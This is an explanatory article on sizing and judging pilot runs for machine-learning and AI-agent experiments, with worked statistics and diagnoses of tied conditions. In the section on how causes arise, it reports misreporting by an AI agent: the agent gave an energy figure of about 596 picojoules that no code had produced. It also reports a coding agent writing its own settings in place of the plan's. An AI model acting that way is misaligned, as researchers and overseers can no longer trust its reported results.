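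Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, provides a way to decide between more cases and more repeats. Data noise comes from the particular questions in a test, since another equally good set might be easier or harder. Prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. If their variances are $\sigma_D^2$ and $\sigma_P^2$, and a model answers each of $N$ questions $K$ times independently, the variance of its average score is

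$$\frac{\sigma_D^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{NK}$$

More questions shrink both terms, while more repeats shrink only the second, prediction noise. Wang found that prediction noise was usually the larger term when two language models answered the same questions, so repeats were often worthwhile. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, a researcher who ignored which questions each model got right would typically need a gap of 11 percentage points between two models for statistical significance. Comparing the models question by question and averaging repeated answers reduced the required gap to between 2 and 4 points.

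These findings are compatible with Kwon's. With only eight cases, the first term stays large however often the researcher repeats them. An experiment needs more cases if the same ones pass or fail every time in the pilot, and more repeats if the answers to a given case keep changing.

### How seed variation depends on the material

Wang's formula treats answers to different questions as independent, but a training seed can change a model's answers to all of them at once. Adding test cases does not remove that variation. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a study of AI agents trained by reinforcement learning, reports a training update that scored from 0.00 to 0.86 across five seeds. An earlier draft of the paper had based a conclusion on one low-scoring run. Another update in the study was stable across seeds, so three seeds might be enough for the stable update but far too few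 for the variable one.

Otterson's experiments, published in July 2026, show how strongly the amount of variation can depend on the test material. The same model wrote five separate sets of tests for each program from the same prompt.

| Program | Planted defects to catch | Defects caught in five draws |
|---|---|---|
| packaging | 69 | 29, 32, 35, 36, 45 |
| idna | 187 | 127 to 132 |
| graph-guard | 22 | 12 every time |

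The results for packaging varied by up to 16 defects, or 23 per cent of the total. A researcher who gave each condition its own first draw could mistake a difference of that size for an effect. For graph-guard, extra draws added nothing. Otterson notes that using five replicates for every program therefore gave unequal precision. A pilot could start with two or three seeds on each program and use the remaining seeds on the programs whose scores vary.

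A program whose results vary little across seeds can still tell conditions apart. After the first set of tests, Otterson had a second model, the critic, write more tests for the defects that remained. Two critics from different companies started from the same first set. On graph-guard, where the first draws never varied, one critic caught 5 more defects than the other in four replicates and 2 more in the fifth. On packaging, they tied in four replicates and differed by 39 defects in the other, because one critic's replies broke a formatting rule and then hit a length limit. A pilot that used three of those five replicates, picked at random, would have had a 40 per cent chance of missing this failure.

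The choice of program also affects whether a pilot reveals ceilings. Otterson had named graph-guard as the pilot program for an earlier experiment with the same critics. Of the four programs in that comparison, only graph-guard produced different results for the critics. On the other three, both critics caught between 98.6 and 100 per cent of the defects, which left almost no room for a difference. A pilot comparing the critics on graph-guard alone would have missed these ceilings, but one run of each critic on every program would have revealed them.

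Three seeds are too few for a pilot meant to measure seed variation. If scores follow a bell curve, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the three-seed estimate to more than six times it. With 12 seeds, it runs from 0.7 to 1.7 times the estimate. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* describes a common rule of 12 participants per group for clinical pilots and explains that the rule is meant for estimating variance, not for detecting an effect. More generally, the paper advises basing a pilot's size on its purpose.

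### Faults that affect only some runs

A metric stuck at the same value in every condition shows up in the first few runs. Other faults are intermittent, such as a dataset that occasionally fails to load or a reply that is cut short. *A simple formula for the calculation of sample size in pilot studies* (Viechtbauer et al., 2015) covers problems that appear with a given probability in each participant, and the same reasoning applies to runs.

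If a fault affects a share $\pi$ of runs, the chance that one run escapes it is $1-\pi$, and the chance that $n$ independent runs all escape it is $(1-\pi)^n$. To see the fault at least once with confidence $\gamma$, the researcher needs this chance to be no more than $1-\gamma$. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-\gamma)}{\ln(1-\pi)}$$

To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault at least once when it occurs in 5 per cent of runs, a pilot needs 59 runs, since $n = \ln(0.05)/\ln(0.95) = 58.4$. *Perceptions of undergraduate medical students on artificial intelligence in medicine* (Jebreen, Radwan and colleagues, 2024) used this calculation to set the size of its questionnaire pilot at 59 participants.

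| Share of runs affected | Runs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Researchers can also start from the number of runs their budget allows and work out how common a fault must be for the pilot to reveal it. *Does radiographic imaging for spinal pain in patients receiving chiropractic care*, a pilot trial, planned for 50 patients, enough to reveal problems that occur in at least 6 per cent of people. Its fallback of 20 patients would reveal only those that occur in at least 15 per cent. Similarly, a six-run pilot would reliably reveal only faults that affect about 39 per cent of runs or more. In Otterson's study, the formatting and length failure eliminated one critic's result in 1 of its 20 runs. At that rate, the fault would appear in a six-run pilot about 26 per cent of the time.

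Six runs may therefore be enough to find a stuck metric but far too few to find an intermittent bug. Since 59 runs would use up more than a third of a 160-run experiment, checking every run for rare faults as the experiment proceeds usually takes fewer resources.

### When a pilot pays

Consider an experiment with eight conditions and 20 seeds each, or 160 runs. A six-run pilot adds 6/160 = 3.75 per cent to the cost. Let $p$ be the chance that the experiment is degenerate and $d$ the chance that the pilot catches this if it is. The pilot then saves 160 wasted runs with probability $pd$, so it pays on average if

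$$160\,pd > 6, \quad\text{or}\quad pd > 0.0375$$

A pilot that catches 90 per cent of degenerate experiments pays if more than about 1 experiment in 24 is degenerate.

A pilot that runs all eight conditions once takes two more runs than one that repeats seeds on fewer conditions, and it gives up the repeated seeds. If two conditions are duplicates, the full experiment wastes at least the 20 runs of one of them, so the two extra pilot runs save runs on average if more than 1 in 10 experiments contains such a pair.

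False alarms add to the cost. If a sound experiment triggers one with probability $f$, and each costs $c$ runs to investigate or put right, the pilot pays if

$$160\,pd > 6 + (1-p)fc$$

In the three-seed pilot with success-or-failure runs, $f$ is 0.44 if only six perfect scores raise the alarm. If 1 experiment in 10 is degenerate and the pilot always catches it, the pilot saves an average of 16 runs and uses up an average of $6 + 0.396c$. It is therefore worth running as long as a false alarm wastes fewer than about 25 runs. Repeating the pilot with more seeds would take fewer runs than that. Abandoning a sound experiment could lose the value of all 160 runs, in which case the pilot would do more harm than good.

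The researcher can avoid most of the extra work by using the full experiment's first run of each condition as the pilot. If nothing needs to change, those eight runs count towards the 160.

A pilot is also less useful when earlier experiments have already answered its question. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research*, built a pipeline that first searches its records from earlier in the same project. It runs a pilot of at most 120 seconds only if those records are not enough to decide whether a research direction deserves a full experiment. On the 25 topics that Liu and colleagues used, the pipeline scored 0.674 overall with these pilots and 0.565 without them. It also used 11 per cent fewer tokens (the units of text a language model processes) than AutoResearchClaw. This suggests that selective pilots can be worthwhile, although they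 test whether a direction is promising and not only whether its metric is degenerate. The team repeated runs of the full system on only one topic, where its score varied from about 0.68 to 0.77.

Otterson's accounts suggest how much money faults in the set-up can waste. In the first experiment, the runs that counted cost $4.23, and invalid or repeated runs cost another $6.82. In the second, after Otterson had added the probe and other checks, the runs that counted cost $15.34 and the rest only $0.13. This drop in waste can't all be credited to the probe, because Otterson had also repaired the faults that spoiled the earlier runs.

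## Deciding whether the pilot passed

AutoResearchClaw requires only that the metric vary across conditions, which is too weak a test because the metric can vary by chance alone. Suppose a researcher tests two classifiers on the same 1,000 messages and gets these scores.

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition A | 0.981 | 0.979 | 0.983 | 0.981 |
| Condition B | 0.980 | 0.982 | 0.978 | 0.980 |

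The means differ by 0.001, so the pilot passes. But the scores also vary between seeds. A's scores differ from their mean by 0, −0.002 and +0.002. The squares add up to 0.000008, and dividing by 2 gives 0.000004. B gives the same figure, so $s_W^2 = 0.000004$ and the standard deviation between seeds is 0.002, twice the gap between the means. Each mean lies 0.0005 from the overall mean of 0.9805, so

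$$s_M^2 = 0.0005^2 + 0.0005^2 = 0.0000005$$

Subtracting the part that luck contributes to averages over three seeds gives the between-condition variance:

$$s_B^2 = 0.0000005 - \frac{0.000004}{3} \approx -0.0000008$$

A variance cannot be negative, so the estimate is zero. With this much seed noise, two equally good classifiers would show a gap of 0.001 or more in over half of such pilots.

This does not show that A and B are equally good. A true difference of 0.001 may exist, but three seeds are far too few to detect it. With $n$ seeds per condition, the difference between two means has a standard error of $s_W\sqrt{2/n}$. To count as significant at the 5 per cent level, an observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen in 80 per cent of experiments, the true difference $\delta$ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

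$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\, s_W\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = 2 \times 2.80^2 \times \frac{s_W^2}{\delta^2} = 15.7 \times \left(\frac{0.002}{0.001}\right)^2 \approx 63$$

The researcher would need 63 seeds per condition, or 126 runs, to compare these two classifiers. That figure is rough because, with six runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true standard deviation extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The right number of seeds per condition could be anywhere from about 23 to 520.

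### Identical first passes that scored 14, 15 and 20

Much larger gaps can also arise by chance. In Kwon's September 2026 study, two code reviewers with the same first-pass prompts found the defect in 15 and 20 of 24 runs, and a third version with those prompts found it in 14. A rule that accepts any difference would have passed this comparison of a prompt with itself. If the runs were independent, two identical reviewers would differ by at least as much as 15 and 20 about one time in five.

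The effect under study was smaller than this gap. A second pass raised one version from 15 to 18 and another from 20 to 22, while the version without a second pass stayed at 14. Someone who saw only the final scores of 22 and 14 might have credited the second pass with eight extra finds, but those two versions already differed by six after the first pass.

Kwon made a cleaner comparison between the first and second passes of the same run. The second pass kept every defect the first had found and added five in total, all in the same piece of code, so the gains might not extend to other code. A pilot can also repeat one condition under two names. The gap between the two copies' results is a direct but rough measure of how much difference to expect from chance.

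### A pass rule in five tests

A better rule is to pass the pilot if the experiment could show a difference that matters, whether or not the pilot showed one. The researcher has to choose $\delta$, the smallest difference that would matter, before looking at the scores. Suppose she would switch classifiers for an improvement of 0.005, or five messages in 1,000. She can then apply five tests, starting with those that need the least computation. Some of their thresholds are conventions that she could tighten.

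**Exact duplicates.** For each pair of conditions, she compares the scores seed by seed. The pair fails if

$$y_{1j} = y_{2j} \quad \text{for every seed } j$$

If two different conditions tie on one seed with probability $q$, they tie on all $n$ seeds with probability $q^n$. Two filters that are each right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, get the same score on 50 messages about 13 per cent of the time, but they do so on three seeds in a row only 0.2 per cent of the time. In the example, A minus B is +0.001, −0.003 and +0.005, so the conditions are not duplicates.

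**Distance from the top and bottom of the scale.** If $U$ is the highest possible score and she hopes for an improvement, she requires

$$U - \bar y \ge \delta + 2s_W$$

An improvement larger than the room above the current score cannot fully show up. The extra two standard deviations keep most runs that score high by chance from reaching the maximum, where part of their advantage would be hidden. Condition A has 0.019 of room, more than the 0.009 required. For an expected decline, she measures the distance from the lowest possible score in the same way.

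A metric's usable range is often narrower than its nominal scale. One tool in Kwon's study produced no output in 7 of its 24 runs, so it could find at most 17 defects. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin's audit from May 2026, found problems at both ends of the scale. On one test of how well an autoencoder's features identify concepts, a version with random weights scored 0.744 and a trained one scored 0.858, so 0.74 was effectively the bottom of the scale. On a similar test using synthetic data with a known right answer, almost all of 35 trained autoencoders scored above 0.99, although a direct measure of how well they had recovered the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

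**Smallest step.** A score based on $M$ right-or-wrong answers moves in steps of $h = 1/M$. A reasonable requirement is

$$h \le \frac{\delta}{2}$$

Rounding to the nearest step can change each score by up to half a step, and the difference between two scores by up to a whole step. A real difference of two steps will therefore still appear as at least one step. With 1,000 messages the step is 0.001, well within the limit of 0.0025. With 50 messages it would be 0.02, too coarse for any $\delta$ below 0.04. Averaging over seeds makes the steps finer, but only if the scores vary from seed to seed.

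The p-values from a significance test can also move in steps. An exact test that compares two conditions on $N$ cases, treating each case as one unit, cannot give a two-sided p-value below $2/2^N$. With five cases the minimum is 0.0625, so no result can be significant at the 5 per cent level. With Kwon's eight cases the minimum was 0.0078, but one version that won on five cases and tied on three had a p-value of 0.0625.

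**Response to the positive control.** The control's mean $\bar y_c$ has to differ from the baseline's mean $\bar y_b$, in the expected direction, by more than chance would explain:

$$|\bar y_c - \bar y_b| > t\, s_W\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

The multiplier $t$ comes from Student's t distribution and is larger than 1.96 because a few runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. With three seeds per condition it is 2.78, so the difference must exceed $2.27\,s_W$, here 0.0045. Suppose a classifier trained on a tenth of the data scores 0.970, 0.972 and 0.968. Its mean is 0.011 below A's, which is more than the threshold, so the metric can detect the change. The gap is about twice $\delta$, so this is a reasonably subtle control.

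Chanin applies the same calculation to two single runs, estimating the noise from five reruns of one autoencoder. The two runs must then differ by at least 3.93 standard deviations. One of the steadiest metrics had a standard deviation of 0.002, so the scores of two autoencoders, each run once, had to differ by about 0.008 to be distinguishable from noise.

The audit also included a control that damaged part of a sparse autoencoder, which has an encoder that turns a network's activity into features and a decoder that turns the features back into activity. Chanin shuffled the decoder and reran six metrics. Three of them barely changed because they depend only on the encoder. One went from 0.858 to 0.857, and the other two stayed at 0.881 and 0.790. These three might be good for comparing encoders, but they would be degenerate in any experiment that changed only the decoder.

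Chanin counts the other three as detecting the damage, but one of them is doubtful. It fell by 0.042, from 0.046 to 0.004, but its noise was so large that the three-seed formula requires a drop of about 0.048.

**Smallest effect the full run could detect.** The formula that gave 63 seeds also gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that the planned run would detect 80 per cent of the time:

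$$\text{MDE} = 2.80\, s_W\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With 20 seeds per condition, the minimum detectable effect is 0.0018. Since the pilot may have underestimated the noise, she should use a cautiously high value for $s_W$. *Interactive Internet-Based Motivational Interviewing Training for HIV Counseling Support Staff*, the protocol for a pilot trial of a training course, uses the one-sided 90 per cent upper confidence limit for the standard deviation to plan its main trial. In a pilot with two conditions and three seeds each, that limit is 1.94 times the estimate. Using it raises the minimum detectable effect to 0.0034, which is still below 0.005.

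The formula suits scores that average over many cases. With only a handful of cases, a researcher can calculate the chance of detection directly, as Kwon did for a test that counts the cases each version wins. Kwon assumed that the better version never loses a case. With eight cases, it would have to win about 80 per cent on average, and tie the rest, for an 80 per cent chance of detection. If it won half on average, the chance would be 14.5 per cent, and raising that to 80 per cent would take 15 cases.

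Here is the whole rule applied to the six scores and the control, for two choices of $\delta$ and a planned 20 seeds per condition.

| Test | Requirement | $\delta = 0.005$ | $\delta = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicates | Scores differ on at least one seed | Pass | Pass |
| Room at the top | At least $\delta + 2s_W$ | 0.019 against 0.009: pass | 0.019 against 0.005: pass |
| Smallest step | At most $\delta/2$ | 0.001 against 0.0025: pass | 0.001 against 0.0005: fail |
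| Positive control | Difference above $2.27\,s_W$ | 0.011 against 0.0045: pass | Pass, but the control's effect is 11 times $\delta$ |
| Minimum detectable effect | At most $\delta$ | 0.0034: pass | 0.0034: fail |

With $\delta = 0.005$, the pilot passes even though its estimate of the between-condition variance is zero. The full run would probably reveal a difference of 0.005 if there were one, so a result close to zero would be informative. The rule also ignores whether A or B is ahead, so it does not favour experiments that seem likely to give the hoped-for answer.

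### Testing 34 metrics against simulated noise

An experimenter can also set a threshold by finding out what results pure noise would produce. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* does this for its 34 metrics. It divides the variance of each metric between the four variants, the three seeds and the nine points in training. Some variance will appear between the variants even if they are equally good, so Chanin estimated how much by simulating 5,000 experiments of the same shape with random numbers in place of scores.

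| Share of variance between variants | How often noise alone exceeded the lower limit | Metrics in this range | Chanin's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 20% | Less than 0.1% | 7 | Reliable signal |
| 10 to 20% | About 2% | 12 | Weak evidence |
| Below 10% | – | 15 | No detectable signal |

All 34 metrics would have passed a rule that required only some variation, but just seven were reliable. Four of those seven belong to the suite's reconstruction group, which measures how accurately an autoencoder reproduces the activity it receives.

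On nine of the 34 metrics, a different variant scored best on each of the three seeds, so a researcher who ran only one seed could have reported any of three winners. Picking winners at random would produce this pattern on about 13 metrics, so these nine cases are not evidence of anything beyond noise. On nine other metrics, the same variant won every time. Random picks would produce that on only about two, which suggests that some of the metrics detect a difference between variants.

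The simulation probably set the threshold too low for some metrics. Its random numbers were all independent, whereas a training seed can shift all nine scores from a run together. One metric tests whether deleting features removes a bias from a classifier. With 20 features deleted, 15 per cent of the metric's variance was between variants and 68 per cent was between seeds. Averaging over three seeds would leave about a third of the seed variance, or 23 per cent, in the variant averages, which is more than the 15 per cent observed between variants. The correction that gave zero for A and B also gives zero here, although Chanin classes the metric as weak evidence. It gives zero for at least two other metrics in that class as well.

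One way to avoid this problem is to keep each run's scores together and shuffle the variant labels across runs. The audit's 12 runs can be split into four groups of three in 15,400 ways, enough to show how large a difference chance produces. With six pilot runs, there are only 20 ways to assign two labels, three to each, and every split appears twice with the labels swapped. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 0.1, so the formulas are needed for a pilot of this size.

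The audit used only one language model for this comparison, and its three seeds give imprecise estimates of the variance shares. It also counts steady improvement during training as noise, so it understates the signal in metrics that rise as they should.

### The Z′-factor in laboratory screening

Laboratories make a similar decision before they screen a large collection of compounds for a biological effect. Zhang, Chung and Oldenburg (1999), in *A simple statistical parameter for use in evaluation and validation*, proposed a way to judge the test itself. The version known as the Z′-factor compares a positive control with a negative control, which should show no effect:

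$$Z' = 1 - \frac{3(\sigma_p + \sigma_n)}{|\mu_p - \mu_n|}$$

Here $\mu_p$ and $\mu_n$ are the means of the two controls, and $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_n$ are their standard deviations. Nearly all of a control's results lie in a band within three standard deviations of its mean, so the fraction is the share of the gap between the means that noise takes up. A Z′ of 1 means there is no noise, 0 means the two bands just touch, and a negative value means they overlap. If the standard deviations are equal, a Z′ of 0.5 requires a gap of 12 standard deviations.

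ICCB-Longwood, a screening facility at Harvard, gives 0.5 as the absolute minimum for a large screen and calls values above 0.9 excellent. *Biochemical characterization of recombinant Avihepatovirus 3C protease and its localization* reports a value of 0.548 for a test of a viral enzyme, based on 60 samples with the enzyme and 60 without it.

Applied to condition A and the classifier trained on a tenth of the data, the formula gives

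$$Z' = 1 - \frac{3(0.002 + 0.002)}{|0.981 - 0.970|} = 1 - \frac{0.012}{0.011} \approx -0.09$$

A screening laboratory would reject this test, yet the pilot passed with $\delta = 0.005$. The results differ because a large screen usually measures each compound once and has to separate single results, while the researcher has only a few conditions and can average 20 runs of each. Averaging divides the standard deviations by $\sqrt{20}$, and the same formula applied to the averages gives 0.76. Using the ordinary Z′ as a pass rule would therefore reject many experiments that repetition makes usable.

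It could also approve experiments that cannot answer their question, because a stronger control gives a higher score. Using a classifier trained on shuffled labels as the control, for example, would give an excellent Z′. The autoencoder audit shows how much the size of the contrast can matter. The metrics' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 when the autoencoders were very different and 0.08 when they were close variants.

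Bar and Zweifach (2020) describe a similar problem in their own laboratory. They ran a screen with a very high concentration of an activating chemical to get a Z′ above 0.5. They suspect this may have kept them from finding the compounds they wanted, which had to compete with that chemical.

They also found little support for a strict cutoff. In their simulation of 40,000 compounds, they set the hit threshold so that 80 per cent of hits would truly be strong inhibitors. A test with a Z′ of 0.5 then found 84 per cent of the strong inhibitors, and one with a Z′ of 0.1 still found 58 per cent. These figures assume that the noise is the same at every level of activity, and weak tests did worse without that assumption. ICCB-Longwood's *Data Analysis/Informatics* page also reports from experience that one type of genetic screen often has a Z′ below 0.5 but has still been productive.

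The sample sizes differ as well. *High-throughput bactericidal assays for monoclonal antibody screening against antimicrobial resistant Neisseria gonorrhoeae* prepared 48 positive and 48 negative controls, whereas a pilot with three seeds estimates each standard deviation from only three runs. ICCB-Longwood finds that real laboratory screens rarely reach the quality seen with controls in the pilot. That warning also applies here, so a researcher whose experiment barely passes should expect the full run to be somewhat worse.

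### Why the pilot's effect size is a poor guide

In *Caution Regarding the Use of Pilot Studies to Guide Power Calculations* (2006), Kraemer and colleagues warn clinical researchers against using the difference observed in a pilot to calculate the sample size of the main study, which in an AI experiment would be the number of seeds. They argue that researchers who do this will most likely abandon some studies worth doing and make the ones they carry out too small.

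Suppose A is truly better than B by 0.002 and the standard deviation between seeds is again 0.002. The right number of seeds is then 16 per condition. In a pilot with three seeds per condition, the observed difference has a standard error of 0.0016, almost as large as the effect.

| Difference seen in the pilot | Seeds it suggests per condition | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 252 | The researcher gives up on a real effect |
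| 0.002 | 16 | The full run has an 80% chance of detecting the effect |
| 0.004 | 4 | The full run has about a 29% chance of detecting the effect |

About one pilot in nine would show a difference of 0.004 or more, and another one in nine would show A and B tied or B ahead. Boston University's *Design considerations for pilot studies in clinical and translational research* (2018) similarly says that a pilot's 95 per cent confidence interval typically includes both positive and negative effects.

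Waiting for a significant result makes the exaggeration worse. If the pilot estimates the noise correctly, a difference has to exceed 0.0045 to be significant with three seeds, so any pilot that reached significance would overstate the true effect more than twofold. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, a tutorial on statistical power, warns that a significant pilot result can mislead researchers who go ahead for that reason alone. *Pilot Studies*, from the US National Center for Complementary and Integrative Health, lists estimating effect sizes for power calculations among the most common misuses of pilots.

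The value of $\delta$ should therefore come from outside the pilot. For a spam filter, it might be the improvement that would justify the cost of replacing the current system. According to Boston University, Kraemer suggests planning from the control group's results alone and basing the target effect on what would be clinically meaningful. In a machine-learning experiment, the control group's results would correspond to the baseline's average score and its variation between seeds. The pilot can also show how long a run takes and how often runs fail, and neither depends on which method is better.

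Even the noise estimate needs more runs than most pilots have. The *CONSORT 2010 statement*, in its extension on reporting pilot trials, cites recommended sizes for clinical pilots that estimate quantities such as the standard deviation. They range from 10 people per group when researchers plan the main trial around a large effect to 75 when they plan it around a very small one. In a pilot with three seeds, using the cautious limit on the standard deviation partly compensates for the small sample but makes the full run longer.

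The pilot's effect size may still help rule out large effects. The *CONSORT 2010 statement* describes a method that makes the pilot just large enough for a one-sided 80 per cent confidence interval to exclude the smallest important difference, $\delta$, if the treatment has no effect. By the formulas above, this takes about 9 per cent as many runs as a full experiment with 80 per cent power, or six seeds per condition instead of 63. A researcher who stopped whenever the interval excluded $\delta$ would discard a true effect of exactly that size one time in five. This might be acceptable if she has many ideas to choose from and can accept losing a few good ones, but it would be a poor basis for reporting that a method does not work.

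## Finding out why the conditions gave the same result

A pilot can show that the conditions tie without showing why, and the fix depends on the cause. Harder cases can help if the task is too easy, but if a setting never reached the program, the researcher has to correct the code instead. The table lists seven causes.

| Cause | What happens | Sign | Test that confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task too easy or too hard | Every condition reaches the top or bottom of the scale | Scores at the limit, although the raw outputs differ | The positive control also scores at the limit, and separates from the baseline on harder or easier cases |
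| Metric too coarse | The real difference is smaller than one step of the score | Equal totals, but different probabilities or different mistakes | A finer measure of the same outputs differs |
| Treatment never applied | The program ignores a setting, runs the same code twice or never uses a parameter | Identical outputs on every case when the seed is the same | The running program has the same settings, or the trained models have the same weights |
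| Seeds not passed on, or stored answers reused | Runs copy one another | Identical outputs across seeds, or replies that arrive almost instantly | A new seed, or an empty store of answers, changes the outputs |
| Measuring fault | The scoring program returns a default value, hides an error or prints a fixed number | Different raw outputs with the same score, often 0 or 1 | The program gives the wrong score to outputs whose correct score is known |
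| Metric that cannot respond | The formula leaves out whatever the treatment changes | The model changes, but the score stays exactly the same | The formula itself, or an extreme treatment that still changes nothing |
| Conditions really equivalent | Different methods lead to the same answer | The methods work differently inside, but their outputs agree | The positive control changes the score, and the treatment still does not |

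An experiment can have more than one of these problems, so the scores may still tie after the first repair.

### How the causes arise

The simplest reason a treatment can fail to take effect is that the program ignores a setting. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (Wong, 2026) describes AI agents that tried to improve a classifier by editing its training script. In one group of runs, the program took five settings from outside the script, including the batch size and the number of passes through the training data. Editing those lines in the script could not change the result, yet some agents kept doing it. Wong was testing how different kinds of memory affect how often agents repeat failed proposals. Agents stuck on an ignored setting had higher repeat rates, so the comparison partly measured the effect of the ignored settings. Wong's system skips training when an edit leaves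 the file unchanged byte for byte, but these edits changed the file without changing what the program did.

Duplicated conditions often come from the code that sets up the runs. In Python, for example, a loop might change the value in the same settings object four times and add that object to a list after each change. All four entries then refer to the same object, so all four runs use the last value. A parameter can also appear in the code without affecting any calculation. In the prompt for their code-writing stage, Liu and colleagues forbid such "dead parameters". The coding agent Trehan and Chopra used sometimes wrote its own settings into the code instead of those in the plan, which left the humans unsure what each condition had tested. In response, they kept the settings in one file and told the agent to refer to it.

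Removing a component also changes nothing if the agent never wrote that component. *EXP-Bench* (2025), a test of whether AI agents can carry out machine-learning experiments, attributes 39.71 per cent of failures in the implementation phase to missing essential components.

Experiments that call a language model can reuse answers by mistake, because programs often store the model's replies to avoid paying for the same request twice. If the program looks up replies by the prompt alone, two conditions that send the same prompt to different models will get the same reply. Repeats with new seeds will also get copies of the first run. Failing to pass the seed to the code does not make different conditions tie, but it can make one coincidental tie look like three separate ones.

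Many measurement faults begin with code meant to prevent crashes. A scoring program might look for a result called "accuracy" and return 0 if it finds none. If the experiment saved its result as "acc", every condition scores 0.

A scaling error can also make a real effect look absent. In one of the 800 autonomous research runs analysed in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a unit error made a battery measurement look ten times less sensitive to one kind of wear than it was. The agent reported that this wear was "essentially undetectable", although the study it was building on had detected it.

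Some metrics work correctly but cannot respond to the treatment. For instance, temperature scaling adjusts how confident a classifier is without changing which answer it ranks first, so it cannot change accuracy. In another run that Fei and colleagues describe, an agent pruned half of a small neural network's connections and calculated its energy use as 1,191.4 picojoules, exactly the same as for the unpruned network. The formula probably counted every multiplication, including those by zero. The agent nevertheless reported about 596 picojoules. No code had produced that figure; the agent had halved the original, assuming that the hardware would skip the zeros.

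Equivalent conditions can give identical results even when the code is correct. A decision tree splits data by comparing values with thresholds. Multiplying every value by ten also multiplies the thresholds by ten, so the predictions stay the same, apart from rounding. An experiment that compares ways of scaling the data for a decision tree should therefore find no difference. K-nearest neighbours would be a suitable positive control because it compares examples by distance, so the choice of scaling usually affects its predictions.

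### The order of the tests

The researcher can save time and computation by starting with tests that need no new runs. Fei and colleagues conclude that evidence of most of the failures they found was already in the files the agent had saved.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises changing one mechanism in each ablation and keeping the seeds, the evaluation and the tuning budget fixed. Comparing the code and settings of two conditions should therefore reveal exactly one intended difference. The conditions are duplicates if there is no difference, and if there are several, a gap between the scores could not be attributed to one mechanism.

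The researcher should read the settings from the running program, because comparing the scripts would not have revealed the ignored settings in Wong's study. She can also compare hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. Wong's system records a hash of the editable files before each trial. In one experiment, 15 series of trials were supposed to start from the same script, but the reset had failed and many had started from different versions. Wong discarded the results and ran all 15 again.

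If a case-by-case comparison shows that the raw outputs differ but the scores do not, the metric or the scoring program is the likely cause. Calculating a few scores by hand helps to tell which. For agents that act on a database, *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) recommends replaying the agent's recorded actions on a clean copy and checking the resulting state. The replay needs no AI model and gives the same result every time, but it works only if the benchmark recorded the actions in a form that another program can repeat.

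The researcher should run one condition twice with the same seed before treating a difference in outputs between conditions as evidence that the treatment was applied. If those two runs differ, chance could also explain the difference between conditions.

**Comparing internal states or model weights** can show whether the conditions differed inside the model. This may require a short rerun if nobody saved the models, but a few training steps are often enough, because two settings that affect training differently should soon produce different weights.

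**Running the positive control** takes at least one new run per seed if the pilot did not include one. If the control changes the score, the metric can respond to a change of that size.

**Changing the difficulty** takes the most work, because the researcher needs new test material and a new pilot. It is the right repair only if the earlier tests have ruled out a fault in the code or the scoring.

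### A worked example: four dropout rates

Suppose a researcher trains four small neural networks to recognise spam, using the same seed but dropout rates of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, which can stop the network from relying too heavily on any one unit. All four networks classify 110 of 114 test messages correctly, an accuracy of 0.965.

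Accuracy on this test can change only in steps of 1/114, or 0.0088, so a tie between good networks is not surprising. If two equally good networks disagree about four messages, exactly one of them is right about each message. They tie if each is right about two, which happens with probability 6/16, or 38 per cent.

The settings files list four different rates, so she moves on to the raw outputs. She first confirms that training twice with a rate of 0 gives the same probabilities. Then she compares the probabilities from all four networks at full precision. Here are two possible results for one spam message.

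| Probability that the message is spam | Rate 0 | Rate 0.2 | Rate 0.4 | Rate 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The networks differ | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| The networks are identical | 0.941276 | 0.941276 | 0.941276 | 0.941276 |

**If the probabilities differ,** the treatment affected the networks and the metric is too coarse. Accuracy treats 0.97 and 0.81 alike because both are above 0.5. Log loss is a finer measure. For a spam message, it is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to spam. The four networks score 0.03, 0.06, 0.13 and 0.21 on this message, and lower is better. She can average log loss over all 114 messages without retraining the networks.

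Log loss also changes what the experiment measures, because it rewards well-placed confidence as well as correct answers. That may be what she wants to measure. Liu and colleagues' benchmark has a dropout topic that lists both accuracy and calibration error, which measures how far a model's confidence differs from how often it is right.

If she cares only about how many messages the filter gets wrong, she needs a larger test set. Let $d$ be the share of messages on which two networks disagree. The difference between their accuracies on $N$ messages then has a standard error of about $\sqrt{d/N}$ if the networks are close. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$, she needs

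$$N \approx 2.80^2 \times \frac{d}{\delta^2}$$

If the networks disagree on 4 messages in 114 and she wants to detect a difference of 0.01, she would need $7.84 \times 0.035 / 0.0001$, or about 2,750 messages. She would also need to train with several seeds to find out whether the difference comes from the dropout rate or from random variation between training runs.

**If the probabilities are identical to the last digit,** the treatment was probably never applied, and she compares the trained weights to check. If the weights differ, the fault is in the evaluation, where the program may have loaded the same saved network four times or reused its stored predictions. She can give each network its own file, clear the stored predictions and repeat only the evaluation.

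If the weights are identical too, the program trained the same network four times. She prints the dropout rate from each network after the program has built it. Suppose all four report 0.2. The code might look like this:

```python
def build_model(hidden_units, dropout=0.2):
    ...

model = build_model(settings.hidden_units)
```

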